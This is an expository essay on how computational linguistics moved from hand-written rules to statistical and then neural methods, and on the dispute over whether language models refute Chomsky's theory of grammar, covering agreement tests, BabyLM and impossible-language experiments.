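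## How and why researchers changed methods

Better results do not fully explain why researchers gave up hand-written rules. In DARPA's translation tests of the 1990s, statistical systems only matched the best commercial rule-based ones. Yet Church and Liberman (2021) recall in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that very few papers at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) were statistical in 1990, and that nearly all were a decade later. Other researchers have studied the change by counting words in the field's papers, tracking authors as they moved between topics, and interviewing people who were there.

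### The vocabulary of 12,500 papers

In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) analysed the text of some 12,500 of the 14,000 documents then in the ACL Anthology, the ACL's free archive of the field's conference and journal papers. They used a topic model, itself a statistical method, which ignores word order and treats each paper as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a set of probabilities for words. The program isn't given the topics in advance. It groups words that tend to occur in the same papers, such as "alignment", "source", "target" and "bilingual", and the researchers then name the resulting topic, in this case "statistical machine translation".

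The first run produced 100 topics, of which Hall and colleagues kept 36. They chose starting words for ten more that they thought the field needed, and ran the program again with all 46 as a guide. They then measured each topic's strength in each year:

strength of topic z in year y = (1/C) × the sum, over the C papers of year y, of the share of each paper's words that belong to z

If a year had three papers, with shares of 50%, 10% and 0%, the topic's strength would be 20%.

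Probabilistic models began to rise as a topic around 1988, well before text classification did. Between 1978 and 2006, the topics that declined most steeply were logical theories of sentence meaning, Schank-style story understanding, and programs that worked out a speaker's plans. Topics concerned with meaning declined as a group until about 2001. In translation, the vocabulary of statistical systems replaced that of older systems.

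Hall and colleagues also looked at the ten papers from 1988 that scored highest on the new topics. Only one came from the ACL's annual conference, while five were from COLING, an international conference with a broader programme. Six either dealt with speech or had authors who had already published on speech recognition, among them the IBM group and Kenneth Church of AT&T. Statistical methods therefore seem to have entered the field largely through people from speech engineering, where they were already normal.

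The method detects changes in vocabulary, which can differ from changes in technique. Eric Brill's *A Simple Rule-Based Part of Speech Tagger* (1992) is among the papers most typical of the classification topic. Brill's program labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on by applying rules, though it learned those rules from a corpus. The topic's most characteristic words include "corpus", "test" and "accuracy", so its rise partly reflects a new way of testing programs, regardless of how they worked.

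### Authors and government tests

Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, used a similar topic model to track how authors moved between topics. For each year from 1980 to 2008, they counted the authors who had written on both topics in each possible pair, then compared the years. The pattern was stable within each of three periods, 1980–88, 1989–94 and 2002–08. Between 1995 and 2001, no year closely resembled any other, because authors kept changing topics.

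Several American government programmes ran between 1989 and 1994. At the Message Understanding Conferences, which DARPA supported, each team's program had to read the same messages and fill in a form about the events they described. Only people who took part in the test could attend. In another DARPA test, computers had to answer people's questions about flights and fares from a database. DARPA also held workshops to bring speech and language researchers together, and strongly encouraged the people it funded to come.

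The usual scores for such tests, recall and precision, came from research on document search. Suppose the correct form has ten entries, and a program fills in eight, of which six are right. Its recall is 6/10, or 60%, and its precision is 6/8, or 75%. Guessing at more entries raises recall but lowers precision, and leaving doubtful entries blank does the opposite.

Anderson and colleagues found that many authors took part in these tests as they moved from older topics to statistical ones. People who had worked on message understanding, for example, later worked on programs that learned to find names of people and organisations in text. The tests also brought in outsiders. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in 1989, 25 were speech researchers. Sixteen of them stopped publishing at ACL conferences once the tests ended, but the other nine stayed, mostly by moving from speech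 to text.

The researchers also measured how many authors stayed in the field from one three-year period to the next. The figure jumped during the tests and fell afterwards, though not to its earlier level. Part of the jump reflects the contents of the archive, the Anthology, which includes the proceedings of DARPA's workshops. Hall and colleagues had found a spike in speech papers that lasted exactly as long as those workshops. But the authors who stayed after 1994 had no such workshops to attend, so the tests probably had a lasting effect.

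### Montreal, 1992

Neither study shows what researchers thought of the change, which made some of them furious. At a machine translation conference in Montreal on 25–27 June 1992, supporters of rules and statistics argued fiercely over the IBM system. Hirst writes that its results were at least as good as those of systems on which others had worked long and hard. To those researchers, it seemed "both impossible and unfair" that a program with no knowledge of language could translate, when its designers knew nothing about linguistics.

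Hirst thinks the critics were wrong about the program, which had learned a great deal about how French and English correspond, including some grammar. The critics only counted something as knowledge if somebody had written it down. But he also thinks the IBM researchers provoked them by flaunting their own ignorance. The group took the facts about word forms that it presented at the meeting from a library book. Hirst was writing some twenty years later and reports the mood of the meeting more fully than the arguments.

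The best-known remark from the quarrel is Jelinek's about firing linguists, but its exact wording is uncertain. Hirst writes that the system improves every time Jelinek fires one, and adds "or words to that effect". Newmeyer's post to a linguists' mailing list, *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, quotes it as "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves". The version in the National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2011) adds that the payroll goes down. Church's *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) quotes a milder sentence and dates it to 1988: "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up."

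According to Wikiquote's entry on Jelinek, he remembered using this milder wording at a workshop in Pennsylvania in December 1988, but the published report of the workshop does not include it. Cox (2010), replying to Newmeyer, found that Jelinek's 2004 slides seemed to trace the remark to a 1988 paper on judging the quality of grammars, and was unsure whether anyone had ever published it. If linguists merely left, the remark was a wry observation, not a hiring policy. The year before the workshop, Jelinek's group had commissioned the Lancaster treebank because it wanted more grammar in its models. Jelinek titled a 2005 article *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists*.

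Eugene Charniak gave up his earlier approach entirely and turned to statistical methods. In the early 1970s he had helped pioneer programs that used stored knowledge to understand stories. In one of his examples, Janet needs money, fetches her piggybank and shakes it. To explain the shaking, a program has to know that piggybanks hold money and that people shake them to get it out. In 1993 Charniak published the first textbook on statistical language processing. In its preface he described his conversion from an approach that was "not going anywhere fast". When the ACL gave him its lifetime achievement award in 2011, he said that his own research up to 1992 was not worth looking at.

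### Whether rules had failed

Charniak complained about the pace of progress, and Church describes his own generation's motives similarly. He writes that the field had been "banging its head" on problems that seemed to require full human understanding. Church and his allies proposed turning to simpler tasks, such as labelling each word's part of speech, which he calls picking low-hanging fruit. They thought doing something simple was better than doing nothing.

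Researchers changed which problems they worked on as well as their methods. Programs with hand-written knowledge had stalled on stories and conversation, while statistical programs did well at tagging words and classifying texts. The topics that declined in Hall and colleagues' curves were mostly the ambitious ones about meaning, which fits this account. For most of those problems, nobody had shown that statistical methods did better. In translation, where both kinds of system were evaluated on the same tests, rule-based systems had not clearly done worse by the time most researchers abandoned them. But adding rules had not led to understanding as soon as researchers had expected.

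### Funders and shared tests

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. The older ones remembered a small community where everybody knew each other. DARPA gave "patient money" without asking for specific results, and a program made its name by demonstrating something no machine had done before. Several credited the change to DARPA officials. One summed up the attitude of Anthony Tether, the agency's director from 2001, as "show me the metrics".

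Hirst confirms that some American programmes put pressure on researchers by requiring the groups they funded to enter shared tests, and that groups that did badly could lose their funding. Demonstrations had suited hand-built systems because the designers could choose the sentences. Tests on unseen text exposed gaps in the rules, while statistical programs usually produced at least a likely guess.

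The tests came too late to have started the change. IBM turned to statistical translation in 1987, and Church published his statistical tagger in 1988. The message understanding tests did not take their lasting form until 1989, and the flight tests began in 1990. The tests better explain why the method spread so quickly from company laboratories to universities.

The interviewees put the rise of shared tests later still, in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They may have been thinking of the voluntary competitions that followed the government ones, or of the long race to improve scores on the Penn Treebank, which appeared in 1993. The researchers acknowledge that these recollections are biased, since all 26 interviewees had succeeded in the field and stayed, and only one worked outside the United States. One described colleagues from linguistics departments who had left because they felt alienated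 by the focus on machine learning, but the study interviewed no one who had left.

### Cheap text

Statistical methods rely on counts taken from text, and for decades little text existed in a form that computers could read. In the early years of machine translation, David Hays's group at RAND marked up Russian texts with their grammatical structure, but this was slow and expensive. The Brown Corpus of 1964, with a million words of American English, still seemed large in the early 1980s. Then publishers and offices began to produce text on computers, and corpora became a by-product of that work. By 1993 many research groups had hundreds of millions of words, and some had billions.

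Getting permission to use text was often harder than storing it. In 1989 the ACL began collecting corpora and arranging licences for researchers, and this led to the creation of the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992. The consortium's first release, in 1993, included 30 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Researchers had previously shipped data on reels of magnetic tape, but a CD-ROM held 650 megabytes and could be mailed as an ordinary letter. So many researchers trained their programs on the same newspaper that critics accused the field of studying the language of the *Wall Street Journal* instead of English. Parsers that did well on the *Journal* did markedly worse on the *New York Times*.

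Statistical methods could overtake rules in the 1990s, but not in the 1950s, because text and computing had become cheap. Lower prices also helped rule-writers, who could test their grammars on far more sentences, but they helped statistical researchers more. A person still had to study each failure and write a new rule, while a statistical program could learn from another million words with no extra human work. The licensing schemes and CD-ROMs came after IBM and AT&T had begun their statistical work, so, like the shared tests, they help explain why the method spread.

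### Converts and newcomers

Charniak is the clearest case of an established researcher whom the new work persuaded, but there were others. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984. Moore had trained in formal grammars and was sure that Jelinek's statistical approach could not be useful. About five years later he began meeting Jelinek regularly at DARPA and ACL events, and he gradually came to appreciate statistical methods, as did much of the field. Persuasion is hard to separate from the government's influence in Moore's case, because DARPA organised many of the meetings where he was persuaded.

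Other researchers never needed persuading. The speech engineers who arrived around 1989 already used statistics, and new students learned whatever methods were current. The field also grew so fast that newcomers would have outnumbered the older researchers in any case. Gururaja and colleagues count 715 authors at ACL venues in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, about 25 times as many. No study has tracked how many of the rule-based researchers of the 1980s converted, retired or left, so the proportions are unknown. But Charniak and Moore both changed their minds in mid-career, within about a decade, so the change in methods did not require a whole generation to die out.

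### Twenty-five years later

Neural networks became dominant some 25 years after the turn to statistics, so the decline of rules did not by itself favour them. In the 1990s computational linguists borrowed heavily from machine learning but remained unenthusiastic about neural networks. Hirst suggests that Minsky and Papert's book had left people generally sceptical of them, and that nobody was sure how to use them for complicated linguistic tasks.

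Researchers disagree about whether shared tests helped or hindered neural networks. Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees blamed the tests for the neglect of neural networks until 2011, saying that funders had no patience with ideas that did not score well at once. Church and Liberman report the opposite view, that the field was slow to see the merits of neural networks because it lacked good ways to check them, and that shared tests later helped. Both views can be right, since Koehn and Knowles's 2017 comparison suggests how the same kind of test could count against neural networks when text was scarce and in their favour once it was plentiful.

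Established tests also help explain why the second change, from statistical to neural methods, was so fast. Statistical methods took roughly a decade to go from a handful of ACL papers to nearly all of them, while neural translation took over at WMT in about two years, on a test that researchers already trusted.

Shared software made switching easier. Interviewees recalled spending most of their time rewriting other people's programs from scratch. With free neural network toolkits, new students needed a few weeks to get started instead of six months. By 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the Anthology cited BERT, a ready-trained transformer from Google that anyone could adapt. Citing BERT doesn't always mean using it, but only two other papers had ever been cited by more than 20% of a year's papers. Some interviewees worried that shared software made it harder to try anything else, because a project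 that did not fit the toolkits took much more work and was likely to get bad reviews.

### Church's pendulum

Church explains the changes more generally as swings between empiricism, which relies on data, and rationalism, which relies on theories and rules. He labels the 1950s empiricist, the 1970s rationalist and the 1990s empiricist again, so he thought the 2010s might bring rationalism back. In earlier work, he had suggested that these swings happen because students rebel against their teachers and so return to the views of their teachers' teachers.

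The evidence for a regular cycle is thin, as Church acknowledges. He drew the curve of the long swing to make a point, and only the shift of the 1990s rests on data, from two surveys by Moore and Jelinek of ACL papers. A reviewer pointed out that a twenty-year swing implies a rationalist peak in the 1930s, when both views were prominent. The labels "rationalist" and "empiricist" also fit some subjects better than others. Church's empiricists of the 1950s are two linguists, a psychologist and Shannon, but most people who built translation programs in that decade were writing rules. In the 1970s, which Church labels rationalist, IBM was counting word sequences.

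The forecast of a return to rules also failed. Church and Liberman wrote in 2021 that the next generation had rebelled, but had revived neural networks instead. They called the metaphors of rebellions and pendulums "unfortunate", because several approaches usually coexist, sometimes in the same person. In their revised account, a method that goes out of fashion survives in a small community until conditions suit it, as neural networks did with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. This fits the history better than a pendulum does, but it offers no way to predict which method will return next.

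Church's other claim, that the field forgets why earlier researchers rejected a method, has better support. He checked three standard textbooks and found that none mentioned Pierce, whose criticism had cost two fields their funding. Only one mentioned Minsky and Papert's objections to perceptrons. Another recommended their book as a good description of the perceptron, so a student might have thought Minsky and Papert favored the method.

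Forgetting the limits of perceptrons had practical consequences. AT&T had a collection of customer comments that people had marked as good or bad for the company. Insults such as "Mickey Mouse" were rarely neutral, but they were bad for AT&T when they described it and good when they described a competitor. Many popular classifiers gave each word a fixed weight and combined the weights, and no fixed weight for "Mickey Mouse" is right in both cases. This is the exclusive-or problem, which a simple perceptron cannot solve. Church thinks it may be why such programs ignored insults, which carry some of the strongest opinions in a text.

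Church also predicted that the easy gains from short word sequences would run out and that researchers would have to deal with relationships between words far apart, as Chomsky had insisted. He was right, but he expected the solution to be richer grammatical descriptions, and it turned out to be attention. He wanted students to learn both sides of the old arguments in case they needed them. He and Liberman reported that by 2021 courses were dropping even more traditional topics to make room for neural networks.

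## Whether language models refute Chomsky's theory

Neural language models also reopened the dispute over Chomsky's theory of grammar. In 2023 Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a paper online arguing that language models refute Chomsky's approach, and linguists replied within months. People on both sides often run together three claims:

1. Engineers can build a machine that handles language without giving it grammar rules.
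2. A learner can acquire a grammar from text without inborn constraints specific to language.
3. Generative grammar is wrong as a theory of the human mind.

Translation systems and chatbots have shown that statistical methods can produce useful language technology. Chomsky accepts this, and has compared the usefulness of Google's translator to that of a bulldozer. But a machine may need far more language than any child hears, so its success does not show that children could learn the same way. Even a machine that learned from as much language as a child hears might learn differently from a child.

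### What counts as success

Chomsky's main complaint about statistical models is that they predict without explaining. In *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012), an interview for the *Atlantic*, he imagines closing the physics department and feeding a computer endless video of what happens outside the window. The computer would predict what happens next better than the physicists could, he said, but nobody would understand anything. He said that better statistics likewise give a closer approximation to the archives of the *Wall Street Journal*, "but you learn nothing about the language".

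In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) hold that machine learning describes and predicts but does not explain. They illustrate the difference with an apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, because of gravity.

Chomsky had already made this argument at an MIT symposium in 2011, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, answered it that year in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Norvig agreed that engineering success is not the goal of science, but counted it as evidence that a model has got something right. He also thought scientists had always valued accurate description. To check, he went through current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged all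 of the work to be more about accurate modelling than insight. The test was weak, as he partly admitted, because he was the only judge and the work rested on existing theories.

Norvig's spelling example is better. In a trillion words of English, the rule "I before E" is right 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers the figure to 75%, because words with "cie", such as "science" and "species", outnumber words with "cei" by almost three to one. So a neat rule can describe the facts badly. He conceded that a table of all four-letter sequences might be far more accurate but still give no concise insight into spelling.

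He made a similar concession about the justices of the US Supreme Court, who all shake hands with one another. A table can list the number of handshakes for up to nine justices, and the formula n × (n − 1) / 2 gives the same numbers. If Congress added a tenth justice, only the formula would give the new number, 45.

A language model is like the formula in that it can handle sentences nobody has written before, but like the table in that nobody can understand it by reading its billions of numbers. Norvig answered that researchers can still learn from where a model succeeds and fails. They have since also looked inside models. The parts that Yao and colleagues found in a Pythia model explain a good deal about how it predicts "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", but not how people choose the word.

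Norvig also re-examined "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and found that, contrary to Chomsky's assumption, every pair of neighbouring words in it had occurred before. He trained a simple smoothed model, without Pereira's hidden classes, on books from 1800 to 1954. The model gave the sentence about 10,000 times the probability of the same words in reverse order.

### Piantadosi's argument

Chomsky's critics had mostly defended statistics as a useful tool. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the published version of the 2023 paper, treats a trained language model as a scientific theory. He compares it to a physicist who is unsure whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance, and who writes one equation that covers both:

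F = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

If measurements of the force F at various distances r fit best when α is close to 0, we choose the inverse-square law. Choosing the number amounts to choosing the theory. Training a language model also chooses a theory, by setting billions of numbers, but it takes further research to find out which theory was chosen.

Piantadosi then points out that engineers built the successful models without any of the principles that generative linguists had called necessary, such as inborn limits on how questions can rearrange a sentence, or a separation of grammar from meaning. In one example, he used a standard case from the argument for innateness, asking ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question. Moving the first "is" to the front gives the ungrammatical "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" ChatGPT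 correctly moved the second. Linguists had argued that children avoid this mistake because they are born expecting rules to depend on phrases rather than word order.

This is a strong argument against anyone who held that no general learner could get such rules from text. One of Chomsky's own examples also fails. He and his co-authors wrote that a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, but Piantadosi notes that models of the time read it correctly. However, the argument is little evidence about a learner with only a child's experience, and Piantadosi became slightly more cautious. He wrote in his draft's abstract that models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language", but in the published abstract that they undermine "strong claims".

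### The linguists' replies

Rawski and Baumont accused Piantadosi of a logical error. They argued that a model that behaves like people does not necessarily work like them, just as a wet person has not necessarily been swimming. Piantadosi replied that he had not meant the argument as a deduction. Scientists become more confident in a theory when it predicts the data, and he thinks the same standard should apply here.

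A match between the behaviour of language models and people is some evidence that they work the same way, but its strength depends on how many other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) gives the example of two clocks that look identical, though one is digital and the other analogue. The paper also lists reasons to think that people and language models differ internally. Models learn by backpropagation, which neuroscientists consider biologically implausible, and they have perfect access to thousands of recent words.

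Their most useful evidence concerns mistakes. Young children make errors like "goed" in 5% to 10% of cases, but English-speaking children make the opposite error ("wang" for "winged") only about 0.2% of the time. The networks researchers had tested since the past-tense debate of the 1980s did not reproduce this imbalance, even when they became very accurate. A network that made the same errors as children, in the same proportions, would be much better evidence for Piantadosi's view than one that made no errors.

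Kodner and colleagues also deny that language models learn without constraints. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks on a few examples that fitted both a rule about structure and a rule about word order. Transformers and LSTMs with attention learned the rule about structure, while LSTMs without attention learned the one about order. So an architecture can favour one kind of grammar even when its designers did not intend it to. Kodner and colleagues suggest that such a built-in preference is a form of Universal Grammar, Chomsky's name for the inborn constraints on human language.

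Piantadosi answers that a learning bias would support Chomsky's theory only if it were specific to language and of the kind that Chomsky proposed. His argument is the stronger one, because a theory that any learning bias would confirm predicts almost nothing. But it also raises the standard for refuting Universal Grammar. He has to show both that a network succeeds without Chomsky's principles and that children have no learning bias more specific to language than the network's.

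The two sides also disagree about learnability theorems. Piantadosi cites a 2007 proof by Chater and Vitányi which, like Horning's, shows that a learner can succeed from correct sentences alone. Their proof allows any computable language as a candidate. Kodner and colleagues reply that it lets the learner make calculations that no computer can carry out. The proof therefore shows that the data contain enough information to learn a language, but not that a child could extract it.

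### Tests of agreement

Agreement between subject and verb has been the most popular test of whether models learn structure. Linzen and colleagues' word-prediction network did badly at it, but two years later Kristina Gulordava and colleagues got much better results from a larger LSTM, also trained only on prediction. They replaced the words of real sentences with random ones of the same grammatical type so that meaning couldn't help, as in "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously". In Italian, the network chose the right form in about 92% of the original sentences and 86% of the nonsensical ones. Italian speakers scored about 95% and 88%.

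High scores on other tests can be misleading. BLiMP, a widely used test set, consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Kodner and colleagues found that in two thirds of its agreement pairs the verb stands right next to its subject. The rest have a noun in between, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", but the subject is always the first noun. A model that made every verb agree with the first noun would therefore get a perfect score on these pairs. It would also get "The keys to the cabinet" right, but it would fail on "Near the cabinets the key is missing", where the first noun is not the subject.

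Good results on a careful test show that text contains enough information for a learner to work out grammatical agreement. Piantadosi's argument would have failed if every network had done badly, but the networks' success does less damage to Chomsky's theory, which is about what people know and how they come to know it. It does refute the supporting claim that word prediction could never produce such knowledge.

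### A child's share of text

The amount of text matters more. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, according to Kodner and colleagues, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on about 300 billion words and word pieces. At that rate a child would need 30,000 years to hear as much. Piantadosi accepts that the gap is at least a few thousandfold, but thinks most of the extra text teaches facts about the world. He cites a 2021 study in which models trained on 10 million to 100 million words learned most of the grammar the researchers tested.

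The BabyLM competitions, which began in 2023, test this. Entrants train a language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category, and the organisers score it on grammar and other language tasks. The first competition drew more than 30 entries. Its organisers reported that the winners, which used an improved transformer design, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams gave the model easy text first and harder text later, as one might teach a child, but this mostly didn't help. In the second competition, the organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher, even with the limit on text.

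These results support Piantadosi's prediction that models could learn from much less text, but the models still do not match a child. A hundred million words is roughly what a ten-year-old has heard, and English-speaking children master agreement and much of syntax by three or four, after hearing about a third as much. The BabyLM text also includes film subtitles and Wikipedia, which toddlers do not learn from, and the grammar score comes partly from BLiMP, which models can partly solve with shortcuts.

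In a stricter experiment in 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers only on transcripts of speech to children, then had the networks form questions like the one about the accordion. The networks predicted the transcripts well, but their questions fitted the wrong rule, based on word order, better than the right one, based on sentence structure. ChatGPT's correct answer therefore doesn't show that a child could learn the rule from what a child hears.

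The networks' failure doesn't show that the rule is inborn, because children see what people are talking about and have reasons to want to understand them, while these networks had only transcripts. A network that learned the right rule from the transcripts alone, without a bias specific to language, would be strong evidence against innateness. If networks kept failing even with pictures and conversation to learn from, the case for an inborn head start would be much stronger. Larger, later models that get every such sentence right cannot settle the question, because the objection is about how much text they need.

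### Impossible languages

Chomsky judges a theory by whether it rules anything out. He told Katz that grammar never depends on simple word order. In "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", the adverb goes with "swim", although "fly" is nearer. When researchers taught people invented languages with rules such as negating a sentence by changing its third word, people could work out the rules, but the usual language areas of the brain did not seem to be active. Chomsky and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models, by contrast, learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Their essay linked to one experiment, Mitchell and Bowers (2020), which found that recurrent networks learned agreement well even from reversed English.

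Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim more thoroughly in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered a 100-million-word BabyLM corpus according to various unnatural rules and trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI transformer, from scratch on each version. They trained five copies per language from different random starting points and measured each copy's perplexity (lower is better) on 10,000 new sentences altered in the same way. The table applies their main rules to "the old dog chased a cat", where # is a marker they inserted at a random place.

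| Rule | Example | Difficulty for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each sentence differently | a dog the cat chased old | Hardest |
| Shuffle all sentences of the same length in the same way | chased the cat old a dog | Next hardest |
| Shuffle within groups of 3, 5 or 10 words | old dog the a cat chased | Easier for smaller groups, and close to English for groups of 3 |
| Put every other word first, then the rest | the dog a old chased cat | Close to English |
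| Reverse the whole sentence | cat a chased dog old the | Close to English |
| Reverse everything after the marker | the old # cat a chased dog | Close to English, slightly easier than full reversal |

Ordinary English was the easiest throughout training. (For the reversed languages, the comparison was with English that contained the marker.)

The researchers also invented a rule based on counting. In their control version, the marker P comes right after a plural verb, as in "They clean P his very messy bookshelf". In the counting version it comes four words later, as in "They clean his very messy bookshelf P". Overall perplexity barely differed, so they measured how well each model predicted the marker, using its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprisal of 1, and 1/16 gives 4. The control had the lowest surprisal throughout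 training, but the model trained on the counting version also learned its rule.

Kallini and colleagues then looked at how it did so. They copied internal values from a model reading a plural subject into one reading a singular subject, to see when this switched the marker from singular to plural. In both the control and the counting languages, the information took the same route, from the subject to the last word before the marker. They call this a natural solution to an unnatural rule. But the result could equally be a concern for them, since it means the mechanism for ordinary agreement can handle a rule that human languages never use.

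These results refute "equal facility" if the phrase means that models learn every impossible language as easily as English. But Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the models' failures are irrelevant. A language in which every sentence is shuffled at random has no word order to learn. One with a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many random languages at once, and any learner would find it hard. They emphasize instead that models learned several structured impossible languages, such as partly reversed English, almost as easily as ordinary English.

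Hunter objected in *Computational Linguistics* in 2025 that the study never compared impossible languages with ones based on phrases. Even the marker right after the verb follows a counting rule, since it is always zero words away. A fairer comparison would put the marker after the verb's whole object, however long, and test whether the model learned this rule more easily than one based on counting words.

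Later studies have pulled in different directions:

- Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, reproduced the difficulty ranking of the shuffled languages exactly with only 10 million words. They then tested 12 natural languages. GPT-2 small mostly found the real language easier than its altered versions, but the separation between real and impossible languages was not perfect.
- *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extends the method to eight more languages and finds no stable boundary. The model often preferred the impossible version, and each real language scored much like its own altered versions.
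- *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports the failure in its title and criticises the ranking of Kallini and colleagues as arbitrary, because no measure says how impossible each language is. Its models had learned several languages, so patterns from one could have affected their judgements of another.
- *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) uses alterations tied more closely to sentence structure and again finds that models learn natural and impossible languages differently.

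So transformers have a weak preference for natural word order, which varies with the language and the test. Kallini and colleagues suggest that it comes from locality. Words that help predict each other tend to be close together in real languages, and large shuffles separate them. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbours together, which would explain why it does so little harm. Chomsky's claim, however, is about phrases, and a preference for locality is not a preference for phrases.

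Bowers and Mitchell go too far, though, when they say that the models are falsified as accounts of human learning because they learn some impossible languages. That would follow only if people could not learn the same languages, and there is little evidence on whether they can. Piantadosi makes the stronger claim that nobody has established which languages are impossible for us.

### Evidence about people

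Whether generative grammar is right about the human mind therefore depends mostly on research into people. Some of Piantadosi's best evidence does not involve language models. He cites reports that some languages, including Pirahã in Brazil, do not embed one clause inside another. Chomsky and two colleagues had proposed in 2002 that recursion, which makes such embedding possible, was universal. Piantadosi also notes that children can learn sequences that mirror themselves, and that monkeys can learn them with difficulty. Some linguists believe that the sound systems of languages cannot have this pattern. If they are right that it is absent, the reason may lie in memory or in how people use language.

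By 2025 linguists were arguing about what it would mean for language models to defeat generative linguistics. In a special issue of the *Italian Journal of Linguistics*, Chesi described the field as in crisis and urged its practitioners to state their theories precisely enough to compete with language models on the same data. Ramchand (2025) asked what it would mean for the field to be over, given that Chesi had called the field only a theoretical perspective. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, thought the crisis had little to do with rigour and more to do with generativists' limited social ambitions. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, thought that models have learned real linguistic structure, but that this is no reason to throw out decades of work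 on what that structure is.

Chesi's proposal would make descriptions of English easier to compare, but a better description could still be wrong about how children learn. If children learned a rule such as "put the marker four words after the verb" as readily as one based on phrases, Chomsky's claim would be seriously weakened, whatever any model did. If they learned it less readily, and a general limit on memory did not explain why, Piantadosi would have to account for a constraint that transformers lack. Nobody can ethically raise a child on an impossible language, so researchers have to use small invented languages, which people may treat as puzzles rather than languages.
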